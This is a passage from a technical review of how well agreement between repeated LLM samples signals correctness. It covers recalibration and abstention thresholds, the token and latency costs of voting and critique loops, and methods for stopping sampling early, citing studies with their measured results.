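*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, July 2026) provides the most detailed test of the agreement rate itself. Fifty-three participants in a graduate computer science course ran three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on questions from GPQA Diamond, a four-option science test, and AIME, whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Each participant compared two conditions, with 50 samples per question at a temperature of 1, for a total of 265,000 samples. On average, 2.5 participants ran the same question under the same condition using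 their own prompts. This helps separate recurring errors from those caused by one person's prompt or by chance.

Ding then measured the rank correlation between the agreement rate and whether the majority answer was right. This gave twelve correlations, one for each combination of the six conditions and two tests.

| Condition | Correlation, GPQA | Correlation, AIME | GPQA results with at least 80% agreement | Share of those that were wrong |
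|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.21 | 0.47 | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, paired with nano | 0.30 | 0.59 | 67% | 43% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, direct answer | 0.26 | 0.55 | 59% | 39% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, reasoning first | 0.38 | 0.58 | 59% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, paired with GPT-4.1 | 0.35 | 0.52 | 62% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.20 | 0.31 | 77% | 48% |

All twelve correlations are positive and remain significant after correction for multiple tests, but none exceeds 0.6. Ding calls the relationship weak, which is fair for GPQA. It is a little harsh for AIME, because a correlation with a yes-or-no outcome cannot reach 1 unless the agreement rate also takes only two values. If every question had a different agreement rate and a third of the answers were right, the correlation would be only about 0.82 even if every right answer had a higher agreement rate than every wrong one.

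When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed on a GPQA answer, that answer was wrong 48% of the time. GPT-4.1, the largest model, had the highest average agreement between samples, at 89% compared with 82% for the mini model on the same questions. Yet its majority answers were right slightly less often, at 48% compared with 52%. Its expected calibration error was 0.41, the worst of the six GPQA conditions. Having the mini model reason before answering reduced its calibration error from 0.30 to 0.22.

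The course participants had not recorded which version of each model they used, so Ding repeated this comparison on 48 questions with known model versions. GPT-4.1's samples again agreed with each other more than the mini model's did, this time at identical accuracy. The differences in calibration error and correlation were in the same direction but too small to be significant with 48 questions.

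Many of the confident errors recurred. For GPT-4.1, 28% of the GPQA questions produced a confidently wrong result for every participant who ran them. On two questions where the correct option was B, everyone got C under several conditions. Some of these errors may come from faults in the test, since Ding notes that a minority of questions look ambiguous or have the wrong answer marked as correct.

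Another possibility is that the model prefers certain letters. Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions and found that the mini model's majority answer kept the same content on only 35% of them. Both models chose option D about 15% of the time, wherever the right answer was. Ding concludes that a meaningful share of the agreement on GPQA reflects the position of the options. The mini model's accuracy also fell from 50% to 29% after the shuffle, but a preference for certain letters does not explain that drop, because the correct answers were spread evenly over the four letters beforehand. The drop may be due to chance, since the confidence intervals overlap, or to a fault in matching the shuffled options to the answer key.

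Ding also tried three of Anthropic's models with ten samples per question, without control over temperature. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest agreement, 94% on average, but was right 58% of the time, compared with 63% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Among answers with at least 80% agreement, Opus was wrong 36% of the time and Sonnet 20%. Of the 14 questions that both GPT-4.1 and Sonnet got wrong, they chose the same wrong option on ten, compared with about five expected from the options each model tended to pick. Agreement between models from different developers is therefore not independent confirmation either.

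On a separate set of 50 GPQA questions, the correlation with correctness was 0.31 for agreement, 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for P(True), but the intervals around these estimates were too wide to rank the three measures. The audit's main models do not reason at length before answering, so its error rates may not apply to models that do.

### Why a model agrees with itself on wrong answers

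Repeated sampling changes only the random draw. The weights and the prompt stay the same, so a misconception learned in training, a reasoning shortcut triggered by the question, or a bias toward a particular multiple-choice option, such as C, will appear in nearly every sample.

Suppose a model is asked 100 questions. It has a firm and correct answer to 55, a firm but wrong answer to 25, and no firm answer to the remaining 20. Agreement between samples will be low on those 20, which identifies them as guesses. It will be high on the other 80, even though 25 of those answers, or 31%, are wrong. Drawing 1,000 samples per question instead of ten would measure agreement more precisely without changing the 31%.

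How well agreement measures confidence therefore depends on how many of a model's errors are arbitrary and how many it repeats. Farquhar and colleagues tested weaker models on trivia and general knowledge, where many mistakes were arbitrary. GPQA has difficult questions with plausible wrong options, which probably lead a model to repeat the same mistake. Ding suggests that post-training may add to the problem by concentrating a model's probability on one answer without making that answer more likely to be right, although the audit does not establish this as the cause.

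### Confident errors in radiology

A confident error matters more when someone acts on it. Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (May 2026) tested 34 models on 200 multiple-choice radiology questions in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*. A radiologist had marked wrong options as high-risk errors if they could plausibly cause serious harm or delay, and had marked some of these as unsafe answers if they also directly supported an unsafe diagnosis or recommendation.

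For eight of the models, the researchers compared a single greedy answer with a vote over 20 samples, or fewer for two of the largest models. They did this with three kinds of prompt: the question alone, the question with a clinician's explanation that included one distracting sentence, and the question with text retrieved from a radiology reference site.

| Condition | Accuracy, single → vote | High-risk errors, single → vote | Unsafe answers, single → vote |
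|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 79.3% → 80.0% | 9.4% → 9.1% | 1.1% → 1.1% |
| Explanation with a distraction | 94.5% → 94.6% | 2.8% → 2.8% | 0.3% → 0.2% |
| Retrieved text | 80.8% → 81.2% | 7.4% → 6.9% | 1.1% → 1.1% |

No average changed by as much as one percentage point. The information in the prompt had a much larger effect. Across all 34 models, an explanation without the distraction reduced high-risk errors from 12.0% to 2.6%, but the explanation's author knew the right answer, so no real deployment could match that reduction.

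Wind and colleagues also used the entropy of repeated samples as a confidence score, scaled so that complete agreement is 100%. With the question alone, confidence averaged 94.9% on correct answers and 87.8% on high-risk errors. When an automated multi-step search supplied evidence, the averages were 96.8% and 93.0%. They conclude that confidence is not a reliable signal of danger. The averages alone don't prove this, because confidence could still rank answers usefully even when the means are close. But a simple cut-off would clearly do badly. In the eight-model experiment with the question alone, 9.1% of answers were high-risk errors, and 6.9% were high-risk errors with confidence of at least 80%. A filter that rejected answers below 80% confidence would therefore have let through about three-quarters of the high-risk errors.

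Combining models did not eliminate shared errors. In panels of three, all the models chose the same wrong option on 5.9% of questions when shown only the question.

### Recalibration without an answer key

A developer can correct scores that are consistently too high by recalibrating them, which means using a separate set of questions to measure how often answers with each raw score are right. If answers with an agreement rate of 0.9 are right only 60% of the time, the program reports 0.6 instead. A common technique, isotonic regression, fits a step function that never falls as the raw score rises. It can create ties but never reverses the order of two answers, so it can greatly reduce calibration error while barely improving how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones.

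Ordinary recalibration needs an answer key. The method of Zollo and colleagues, called BASC and first released in April 2026, uses agreement as a substitute:

1. The model answers each of several hundred unlabelled questions twice.
2. The program records $B = 1$ if the two answers match and $B = 0$ if they don't.
3. It computes a raw score $U$ for the first answer, such as the average probability of its tokens.
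4. It fits an isotonic function that predicts $B$ from $U$.

When the system is in use, the model answers once and the program converts that answer's raw score into a confidence. A single match reveals little about one question, but the matches average out over questions with similar scores. If $S$ is the chance that a fresh answer would match the first, then

$$\mathbb{E}[B \mid U] = \mathbb{E}[S \mid U]$$

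For example, if 100 answers have raw scores near 0.95 and the second answer matches the first 72 times, the program will report 0.72 for later answers with that score. Zollo and colleagues also tested a version that first uses the same kind of agreement data to learn a better raw score from the model's internal state. The table gives averages over their 36 combinations.

| Confidence signal | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
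|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.268 | 0.281 | 0.635 |
| Token probabilities | 0.197 | 0.222 | 0.655 |
| BASC on token probabilities | 0.069 | 0.167 | 0.647 |
| BASC with a learned score | 0.084 | 0.159 | 0.708 |
| Agreement over 100 samples | 0.090 | 0.125 | 0.836 |
| Same method with an answer key | 0.051 | 0.147 | 0.732 |

As expected from the technique, BASC cut the calibration error of token probabilities by about two-thirds but did not improve their AUROC. Agreement over 100 samples had a slightly higher calibration error than BASC but was much better at separating right answers from wrong ones, so a single answer evidently carries only part of the information in 100 samples.

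BASC comes with a mathematical guarantee, but the guarantee concerns agreement and not truth. If $C$ is the reported confidence and $Z$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, then

$$\bigl|\mathbb{E}[Z \mid C] - C\bigr| \le \bigl|\mathbb{E}[S \mid C] - C\bigr| + \bigl|\mathbb{E}[Z - S \mid C]\bigr|$$

The first term on the right is the error in predicting agreement. It shrinks as the calibration set grows, but the proven rate is so slow that halving the bound takes more than 64 times as many questions. The second term is the gap between agreement and correctness. Unlabelled data cannot reduce this gap, so answers that reflect a model's stable misconceptions will still receive high confidence. Consistent with this, ECE with a learned score was about 0.05 on mathematics and 0.12 on factual questions.

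The calibration questions should also resemble those that users will ask. When Zollo and colleagues fitted BASC on one mathematics dataset and tested it on another, the version based on token probabilities had an ECE of 0.140, worse than the 0.101 of the uncorrected probabilities. The learned score did better, at 0.095. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) instead trains a reasoning model to state its own calibrated confidence, which changes the model's weights.

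### From a score to hedging or abstaining

An agreement score affects honesty only if it changes what the user reads. The simplest rule sets two thresholds. The program gives the answer plainly if the score is above the higher threshold, adds an expression of doubt if it falls between the two, and replaces the answer with "I don't know" if it is below the lower one.

Raising the lower threshold reduces errors among the answers given but also reduces coverage, the share of questions the system answers. Suppose the samples are unanimous on 50 of 100 questions, with 45 right. The agreement rate is between 0.7 and 0.9 on another 30, with 21 right, and lower on the last 20, with 6 right.

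| Rule | Coverage | Errors among answers given | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 100% | 28% | 0 |
| Answer at 0.7 or above | 80% | 17.5% | 6 |
| Answer only if unanimous | 50% | 10% | 27 |

No threshold gets the error rate below 10% here, because all the samples agree on the wrong answer in the remaining five errors. Ding's results show that a threshold can leave many questions unanswered while barely lowering the error rate. If GPT-4.1 had answered every GPQA question, 52% of its answers would have been wrong. Requiring 80% agreement leaves 23% of the questions unanswered and lowers the error rate only to 48%. For the mini model with reasoning first, the same threshold reduces errors much more relative to the coverage lost, lowering the error rate from 42% to 28% while leaving 41% of the questions unanswered.

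The right threshold depends on the cost of a mistake. If a wrong answer does $L$ times as much harm as a right answer does good, and abstaining is neutral, the system should answer only when the probability $p$ of being right satisfies

$$p > \frac{L}{1 + L}$$

If a correct answer gains 1 point, a wrong answer loses $L = 4$ points and abstaining scores 0, answering is worthwhile only when the probability $p$ of being correct is above 0.8. For this threshold to work, $p$ must be a calibrated probability. A developer who used GPT-4.1's raw agreement rate as $p$ would gain 0.52 points and lose 4 × 0.48 = 1.92 points per GPQA answer on average, and would do better to abstain every time.

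Instead of abstaining, a system can pass uncertain questions to a stronger model, but this helps only if that model is better on those questions. In Ding's simulation, sending low-agreement questions up through the GPT-4.1 family gave at most 36% accuracy, while using the mini model for every question gave 40%.

Zollo and colleagues tested abstention rates from 5% to 90%. As the system withheld more answers, the accuracy of the remaining answers rose faster with BASC's learned score than with token probabilities or stated confidence. With stated confidence, accuracy stopped improving once the system withheld about half its answers. BASC's average confidence stayed close to the actual accuracy for both the answers given and those withheld, so the developer could estimate how many wrong answers a threshold would let through and how many correct ones it would withhold before setting it.

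Long answers also require deciding how correct an answer must be. Huang, Liu and colleagues' system answers only if it is confident enough that the answer reaches a chosen level of quality.

The wording of the hedge also matters. Before telling a user "There is a 70% chance that it was 1869", the developer needs evidence that answers with this score are right about 70% of the time. "Seven of ten attempts gave 1869" doesn't need that evidence, because it describes the model's behavior rather than the canal and is accurate whatever the true date. Neither wording would help with the copywriter model, because if its false date came up in nine of ten replies, it would pass a threshold of 0.8 and appear without a hedge.

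## What the methods cost in tokens and waiting time

Critique steps and extra samples use more tokens than a single answer and usually make the user wait longer, but waiting time doesn't always rise with token use. Providers charge by the token, so the price depends on the total number used. Latency, the user's waiting time, depends on which steps have to run one after another. A critique can't begin until there is a draft, so the user has to wait for each step in turn. The samples in a vote don't depend on one another and can run at the same time, in which case the user waits only for the slowest, though every sample adds to the price.

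### A worked example

Suppose a model writes 100 tokens a second. A plain 300-token answer takes three seconds. In a loop like Reflect's, the model then writes a 60-token rating, finishing at 3.6 seconds. If the rating is high enough, the program releases the answer. Otherwise the model writes a 200-token critique, finishing at 5.6 seconds, and a 300-token revision, finishing at 8.6 seconds. These times exclude prompt processing, the work the model does on its input before it writes anything.

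| Procedure | Tokens written | First visible word | End of answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 300 | almost at once | 3.0 s |
| Critique loop, draft accepted | 360 | 3.6 s | 3.6 s |
| Critique loop, draft revised | 860 | 5.6 s | 8.6 s |
| Vote over ten equal samples | 3,000 | 3.0 s | 3.0 s |

If the program revises only 20% of drafts, the average is 360 + 0.2 × 500 = 460 tokens, about 1.5 times as many as a single answer. Four in five users wait 3.6 seconds and one in five waits 8.6 seconds, for an average of 4.6 seconds.

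Users may notice the delay before the first word more than the total delay. Chat services usually display text as the model writes it, but neither method can do that with the first draft, because the critique may change it or a different answer may win the vote. A developer could show the draft and correct it later, but the user may already have read a wrong answer and closed the window.

The vote looks fast in the table only because all ten samples have the same length. If one of them runs to 900 tokens, the vote uses 3,600 tokens and takes nine seconds, unless the program stops once the result is settled. Every figure is also higher for models that reason before answering. With 5,000 tokens of reasoning before each 300-token answer, ten samples would use 53,000 tokens and take at least 53 seconds.

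### Reading the prompt, and what caching saves

Providers charge for the tokens a model reads, usually at a lower rate than for those it writes. In a critique loop, the model reads many tokens because each step includes the earlier text again. Suppose the constitution and instructions take 1,000 tokens and the question takes 50. The model reads 1,050 tokens before writing the draft, 1,350 before the rating, which also requires the draft, and 1,410 before the critique. In total, it reads 3,810 tokens to write 860.

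Prompt caching reduces the computation needed to process repeated text. As a model processes a prompt, it computes an internal state for each token. The provider can store these states and reuse them when a later request opens with the same text. Each state depends on all the tokens before it, so the match has to start at the first token, and changing one word near the top makes the stored states after it unusable.

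Caching works well for a vote because all ten samples share one prompt, which the system needs to process only once. It also helps a critique loop if the developer puts the fixed text first. The prompts Bell and colleagues published for Reflect put the constitution before the user's message in two of the three calls. The third, the rating prompt, puts the constitution after the conversation, so requests from different users share only a few opening words. Putting the constitution first would fix this. Caching doesn't help with the tokens the model writes, so it can shorten the pauses between steps but not the 8.6 seconds in the example.

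### Reflect's overhead, measured

Bell and colleagues counted tokens for GPT-4.1-mini under two constitutions: the unusual one, which has twelve principles, and the simple one, which asks for honesty, helpfulness and harmlessness. They compared Reflect with their constitutional version of Self-Refine, which they either stopped after one cycle or ran in full.

| Constitution | Procedure | Average tokens | Multiple of the draft | Violations |
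|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve principles | Draft only | 742 | 1.0 | 7.7% |
| Twelve principles | Reflect | 3,717 | 5.0 | 3.5% |
| Twelve principles | Self-Refine, one cycle | 7,277 | 9.8 | 1.8% |
| Twelve principles | Self-Refine, full | 20,744 | 28.0 | 1.4% |
| Three principles | Draft only | 159 | 1.0 | 0.27% |
| Three principles | Reflect | 591 | 3.7 | 0.20% |
| Three principles | Self-Refine, one cycle | 4,502 | 28.2 | 0.60% |
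| Three principles | Self-Refine, full | 9,267 | 58.2 | 0.53% |

On the twelve principles, using more tokens led to fewer violations, but the number of tokens needed to remove each further violation rose steeply. Each answer received twelve ratings, so Reflect removed about half a violation per answer, using roughly 5,800 extra tokens for each violation removed. One cycle of Self-Refine removed more violations but used about 9,300 tokens for each. Going from one cycle to the full loop took about 256,000 tokens for each further violation removed.

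The model already followed the three principles, and Self-Refine's extra revisions left more violations of them than the unrevised drafts had, though the difference was only a few ratings. The full loop used 58 times as many tokens, with no sign of any benefit.

Bell and colleagues suggest that the overhead depends on how well the model already follows the constitution, because good drafts need fewer revisions. Consistent with this, Self-Refine revised 60% more answers under twelve principles than under three. But the twelve principles also make every prompt and list of ratings longer. Relative to the draft, Self-Refine's overhead was higher on the easier three-principle constitution, probably because its prompts, which include worked examples, are much longer than the 159-token baseline.

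These counts don't separate input from output tokens, so we can't calculate a price from them. Bell and colleagues didn't measure latency.

### Twenty samples for one more right answer

*Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (Chiyan Loo, October 2025) argues against routine voting on the basis of cost. Loo tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google has since superseded. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several documents, Flash-Lite gained 0.4 percentage points from 20 samples while using about 20 times the tokens. Loo tested this model on 250 questions, so the gain amounts to one question.

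Pro scored 98% on MATH-500, a set of competition math problems, with one sample per problem. It reached 99.2% with three samples and 99.6% with 15, which took about 15 times the tokens. Per hundred problems, that is 1,400 extra samples for 1.6 more right answers, or 875 samples for each one. Most of the gain came from going from one sample to three, which took about 167 extra samples per additional right answer, compared with 3,000 for going from three to 15.

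Flash-Lite's accuracy on MATH-500 rose up to about ten samples and fell slightly after 15. Loo reads this as evidence that extra samples add noise to problems the model already solves. That conclusion is doubtful as a claim about voting, because the study didn't count votes but had a second model read all the samples and pick the most consistent answer. The second model may have done worse because the prompt was longer, as Chen and colleagues suspected of their universal method. A slight fall over 250 rows could also be chance.

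The argument against the extra computation still holds despite these objections, but only for easy tests. When a model is right 98% of the time, there are almost no errors for a vote to correct. Loo accepts this limit and recommends keeping repeated samples for problems that a model often gets wrong in a single pass.

### Measured waiting times

Generating samples in parallel can add almost no waiting time. At each step the chip must load the model's weights from memory, which takes longer than the arithmetic for one token, and 16 samples can share the same load. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling*, measured this on s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model that wrote 22.7 tokens a second on its own. Going from one sample to 16 improved its score on MATH-500 by nearly 10% and added almost no latency. Going to 64 samples improved the score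 only slightly more, and latency began to grow because each unfinished sample also takes up memory.

To reach about 83% accuracy, a single pass with longer reasoning needed roughly 2,500 tokens and self-consistency voting needed 21,600, but voting finished 1.6 times as fast. These results hold for a machine with few requests to serve. On a busy server, other users' requests already fill the spare capacity, so 15 extra samples will slow some requests down.

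Taking more samples adds much more waiting time when answers are long. Park, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Funnel of Thoughts*, ran a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on 30 problems from the AIME mathematics competition, using one A100 chip. One sample per problem took 4,145 seconds in total, or 138 per problem, and 32 samples took 21,561 seconds, or 719 per problem. Tokens rose 35-fold, from 0.37 million to 12.88 million, while time rose about fivefold. Accuracy rose from 53.3% to 76.7%, or from 16 problems to 23. Each additional right answer took an average of 133 extra samples, far fewer than the 875 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, because these problems were hard enough for voting to help.

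Part of the delay comes from stragglers. Park and colleagues collected 115,200 samples from six models on four mathematics tests.

| Outcome | Share of samples | Average length in tokens | Time at 100 tokens a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 90.5% | 5,575 | 56 s |
| Wrong answer | 7.4% | 16,128 | 161 s |
| No answer | 2.1% | 31,319 | 313 s |

If the samples without an answer were scattered at random, 19% of ten-sample votes would include at least one. In those cases, the user would wait more than five minutes for a sample that can't contribute a vote. In practice, these samples probably cluster on hard problems, so fewer questions would be affected, but each would tend to have several of them.

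The best timings for critique come from *Finding the Sweet Spot* (Butler, Kozodoi and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at Amazon Web Services and the retailer Zalando. They had ten models review and update their answers once or three times, without a constitution, and timed each request from input to finished response. On 100 mathematics problems, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 74% without review, 86% after one review and 88% after three. With a 4,096-token budget for built-in reasoning, it scored 93%, taking 27.9 seconds and costing 2.2 cents per problem. With a 1,024-token budget, built-in reasoning was less accurate than one review at the same latency.

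The choice of model sometimes mattered more than the scaffold. In writing database queries, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 71% accuracy after three reviews and took over 35 seconds, while Nova Lite, a small Amazon model, reached 74% after one review in about three seconds. Review lowered accuracy for several models on this task, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which dropped by about 4.8%.

Butler and colleagues describe the differences between their best configurations as significant at the 1% level, but their procedure can make even small gaps look certain. They drew 100 bootstrap resamples of the questions and ran t-tests on the resulting averages. With 100 problems, a score of 86% has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the jump from 74% to 86% is probably real, but the step from 86% to 88% may well be due to chance.

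### The same tokens spent on longer reasoning

A developer could also use the extra tokens to let the model reason for longer without a scaffold. Several studies compare one long chain of reasoning with a vote over several shorter ones at equal budgets, and their results conflict.

*The Sequential Edge* (2025) makes the strongest claim for longer sequential reasoning. Sharma and Chopra tested five open models on AIME and on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. In one condition, the model answered three, six or nine times independently, and a vote over those answers decided the result. In the other, it took the same number of steps in sequence, with a request at each step to look for gaps and errors in its earlier reasoning. The sequential method scored higher in 43 of 45 comparisons. The largest gap was on AIME 2025, where Qwen3-235B scored 76.7% with six sequential steps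 and 30.0% with six votes.

This is hard to reconcile with Huang and colleagues' finding that unaided review doesn't improve reasoning, but the design may explain the difference. Sharma and Chopra limited every attempt to 4,096 tokens, while the right answers in Park and colleagues' collection averaged 5,575, though those came from different models. An independent attempt that hits the limit contributes no answer, whereas the next step in a sequence can continue from where the last one stopped. Much of the advantage may therefore come from finishing the problem, and little from correcting mistakes. On GPQA, Kimi-K2 never gained more than 2.5 points. Each AIME test also has only 30 problems, so one problem moves the score by 3.3 points.

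The budgets were equal only in tokens written. If each attempt uses its full allowance, the model writes 24,576 tokens over a six-step sequence and also rereads 61,440 tokens of its earlier work. Independent samples don't require this rereading. At 100 tokens a second, the sequence would take about 246 seconds and the parallel vote about 41. Sharma and Chopra acknowledge that the delay is substantial but don't measure it.

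Tokens are hard to count when commercial models hide their reasoning. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) compares a single model with teams of cooperating models, which is a different method from voting. It matches them by the thinking budget requested, because the token counts that providers report are unreliable. With a budget of 10,000 thinking tokens, Gemini 2.5 Flash reportedly used only 1,267. With a budget of 100, a team working in sequence scored 46.2% and the single model 33.3%, but the team wrote 527 visible words and the single model 138. Some of the team's lead probably came from reasoning in this visible text, which the budget did not cover.

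Other studies favour votes. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) prompted three reasoning models to wait and think more when they would have stopped. Accuracy sometimes fell as the reasoning grew longer, but it held steady or rose when the same budget was spent on parallel attempts. In *ParaThinker* (2025), a single line of reasoning stopped improving after 32,000 tokens, while several parallel lines kept improving at the same total budget. ParaThinker trains the model to combine its parallel lines, so the result applies only partly to a plain vote.

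Voting does worst when each step depends on the one before. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested long sequences of simple operations. When Gemma 3 answered without reasoning, a vote among its samples did barely better than one sample, and much worse than a single sample that used the same number of tokens to reason. *Reasoning Cache* (2026) reports a similar result on olympiad mathematics, using a method that alternates between reasoning and summarising. One run of this method, given 256,000 tokens, did significantly better than a vote over 16 runs of 16,000 tokens each.

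Most of these results fit the explanation that lengthening an attempt helps until the model has worked through the problem, after which starting a new one helps more. Summaries may extend the useful length of an attempt by keeping the model on track.

These comparisons all measure accuracy. The tradeoff is different for a developer who wants a confidence score, because a single line of reasoning yields no agreement rate, however many tokens it uses. A useful score may need only two samples if agreement is combined with stated confidence, as Del and colleagues did. Two samples use about twice the tokens of one, but if they run in parallel on a machine with spare capacity, the wait is little longer than the slower sample takes.

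## How sampling can be stopped early or made cheaper

In a vote of fixed size, the model answers an easy question as many times as a hard one. If the first few answers to the Suez Canal question are all 1869, another thirty will rarely change the result. *Let's Sample Step by Step* (Aggarwal, Madaan and colleagues, 2023) proposed Adaptive-Consistency, which draws one answer at a time and stops once the most common answer is unlikely to change.

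### A stopping rule for the vote

After each sample, the program counts the votes for the leading answer, $v_1$, and for the runner-up, $v_2$, and ignores the rest. Let $p$ be the leader's share of these two answers if the model went on answering forever. The rule starts from a uniform prior, which treats every value of $p$ between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Given the votes, the probability that the leader is the true majority is then

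$$P(p > \tfrac{1}{2} \mid v_1, v_2) = \frac{\int_{1/2}^{1} p^{v_1}(1-p)^{v_2}\,dp}{\int_{0}^{1} p^{v_1}(1-p)^{v_2}\,dp}$$

If all $n$ answers match, this is $1 - (1/2)^{n+1}$, which is 0.9375 after three answers and 0.969 after four. With the threshold of 0.95 that Aggarwal and colleagues used, the program therefore stops at four. With one dissenting answer, it stops after seven samples at the earliest, split 6–1, and with two, after ten, split 8–2. The canal votes of 7, 2 and 1 give 0.945, so the program would draw an eleventh answer.

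With a cap of 40 samples on most tasks, Adaptive-Consistency used 3.3 times fewer samples on average and lowered accuracy by less than 0.1 points. The largest reduction was 7.9 times, on logic expressions that are either true or false. The models tested, which included GPT-3.5, are now obsolete. The figures also depend on the cap. Because the method always draws at least four answers, it can cut at most 90% of the samples when the cap is 40 and 75% when it is 16.

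*Reliability-Aware Adaptive Self-Consistency for Efficient Sampling in LLM Reasoning* (Kim, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested the same rule on newer open models with a cap of 16 samples. Computation fell by 71% for Gemma-3-27B on GSM8K, close to the maximum possible, but by only 7% for Llama-3.2-3B on olympiad-level mathematics, where the model's answers seldom agreed. The rule therefore saves the most computation on questions where voting was hardly necessary.

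The 0.95 threshold does not limit errors to 5%, because the program checks after every sample and each check is another chance to stop on a lucky streak. If a model gives one answer 51% of the time and another 49%, the program settles on the less common one within ten samples in about 10% of runs. Aggarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the rule can trigger before the majority is stable. This does little harm to average accuracy, since so close a split would be almost a toss-up after 40 samples too. It matters more to a developer who wants to know how consistently the model gives the same answer.

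### Giving confident answers more weight

Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, reduced the number of samples by weighting the votes. In their method, CISC, the model rates each finished answer, and the program turns the ratings $c_i$ into weights:

$$w_i = \frac{\exp(c_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(c_j/T)}$$

CISC picks the answer with the largest total weight. If three samples answer 1867 with a weight of 0.14 each and two answer 1869 with a weight of 0.29 each, a plain vote returns 1867, but CISC returns 1869, by 0.58 to 0.42. The setting $T$ controls how much the ratings matter, and when it is very large, CISC gives the same result as a plain vote.

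The best rating was the probability the model assigned to "1" when asked to mark its answer 0 or 1. With it, ten weighted answers were as accurate as 18.6 unweighted ones on average, a 46% reduction in samples. A stated score from 0 to 100, which needs no token probabilities, reduced samples by 30%. With ten samples, the relative gain in accuracy was only 1.1%, but accuracy rises so slowly after the first few votes that matching this gain without weighting takes many more samples. The gain may not carry over to newer models, since none of the confidence weightings that Althoubi tested reliably beat the plain vote.

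Calibration is also a limited guide to which confidence signal to use in CISC. The best-calibrated signal, a stated 0 or 1, had an expected calibration error of 0.005 after rescaling but saved the least, at 10%. Taubenfeld and colleagues explain this with an example of a model that is right 95% of the time on easy questions and 5% on hard ones. If it always gives those rates as its confidence, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't help choose between two answers to the same question. The rating that worked best for CISC was somewhat better than chance at this, scoring a right answer above a wrong one to the same question 62% of the time.

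In January 2026, Kim and colleagues described ReASC, which combines confidence with early stopping. It first draws one answer, scores its confidence from the least certain stretches of the text, and returns that answer if the score is high enough. Otherwise it keeps sampling under the rule from Adaptive-Consistency, but confident answers add more than one vote. An answer whose confidence is one standard deviation above average counts as about two votes.

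On GSM8K with Gemma-3-4B, ReASC used 71% less computation than a vote over 16 samples, and accuracy fell from 92.1% to 92.0%. Much of that reduction comes from the older rule, which cut computation by 62.5% on its own. ReASC used 23% less computation than the older rule. For about half the questions, ReASC accepted the first answer, and 97.8% of those answers were right.

The 71% figure comes from a version that set its thresholds using 128 questions with known answers. A version that didn't need known answers saved 69%, but it set its thresholds from the first answers to the whole test set, which a live service would have to collect beforehand. Kim and colleagues also warn that the method may struggle with systematically overconfident models. This is a concern for models that reason at length, because Althoubi found that in one of them, a high probability for the final answer predicted error.

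### Ending unpromising chains

Funnel of Thoughts (Park and colleagues, August 2026) saves tokens within each attempt. It starts 32 chains of reasoning in parallel and pauses them after 6,000, 10,000 and 14,000 tokens. At each pause, it records the vote of any chain that has already given an answer. It then counts hesitation markers such as "Wait" and "perhaps" in the other chains, continues the two-thirds with the fewest per thousand characters, and ends the rest.

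Hesitation only weakly predicts error in any one chain, but the most hesitant tenth of chains were right 66% of the time, compared with 97% for the least hesitant tenth. Pruning changed whether the final answer was right in only 20 of 3,600 cases, correcting 12 answers and making 8 wrong. On the 30 AIME problems, it cut the average wait from 719 seconds to 448 and the number of tokens by 34%.

The 56% reduction that the paper highlights on those problems counts only attention, the part of the computation that grows fastest with length. Total computation fell by 29% across the main tests. The method also needs a large pool of chains. It slightly lowered accuracy with eight chains and left it unchanged with around 16.

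Early stopping works better on easier questions and pruning on harder ones. On the easier mathematics tests, Adaptive-Consistency, which stops early, reduced attention computation by 66%, and Funnel of Thoughts, which prunes, reduced it by 42%. On the AIME problems, Adaptive-Consistency reduced it by 45% and Funnel of Thoughts by 57%, because agreement came slowly and the failing chains were long. Combining pruning with a stopping rule that adapts to difficulty reduced total computation by 81% and lowered accuracy by 0.4 points.

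### Stopping with a guarantee

*CITE* (Ota, Iwase and colleagues, 2026) introduces a stopping rule whose error limit holds no matter how often the program checks whether to stop. The developer names a target answer in advance and sets an error level $\varepsilon$, such as 5%. If the target is not the model's single most common answer, the chance that CITE ever certifies it as the most common is at most $\varepsilon$.

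The proof treats the test as a series of bets. A gambler starts with one unit of money and bets on each sample that the target is more common than a rival answer. CITE requires the gambler to reach $3/\varepsilon$ units, which is 60 at the 5% level, when betting against the current runner-up. If the target isn't more common than the rival, the bets are not in the gambler's favour, and the chance of ever reaching 60 units is at most 1 in 60. CITE also computes a lower bound on the target's share and an upper bound on the share of any answer that has not yet appeared, and certifies the target only if the lower bound is higher. After four matching answers, the upper bound is still 0.67, so CITE can't stop there.

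On emergency-room questions, where Qwen3-30B's answers were concentrated, CITE certified at least 98% of targets after about 12 samples on average. In a simulation with a less dominant leading answer, it needed about 234 samples. As Ota and colleagues stress, the certificate does not show that an answer is true. CITE can certify a misconception if the model repeats it often enough.

*Adaptive Self-Consistency* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of samples by using the model's probabilities for all the possible answers. In one of the paper's examples, Llama-3.2-3B finished its reasoning on a four-option question with probabilities of 26%, 43%, 21% and 10%. An ordinary vote records only the option the model draws, while the paper's method, ASC-D, uses all four probabilities. Its betting scheme is much like CITE's, and the developer doesn't have to name a target but does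 need to know the list of possible answers.

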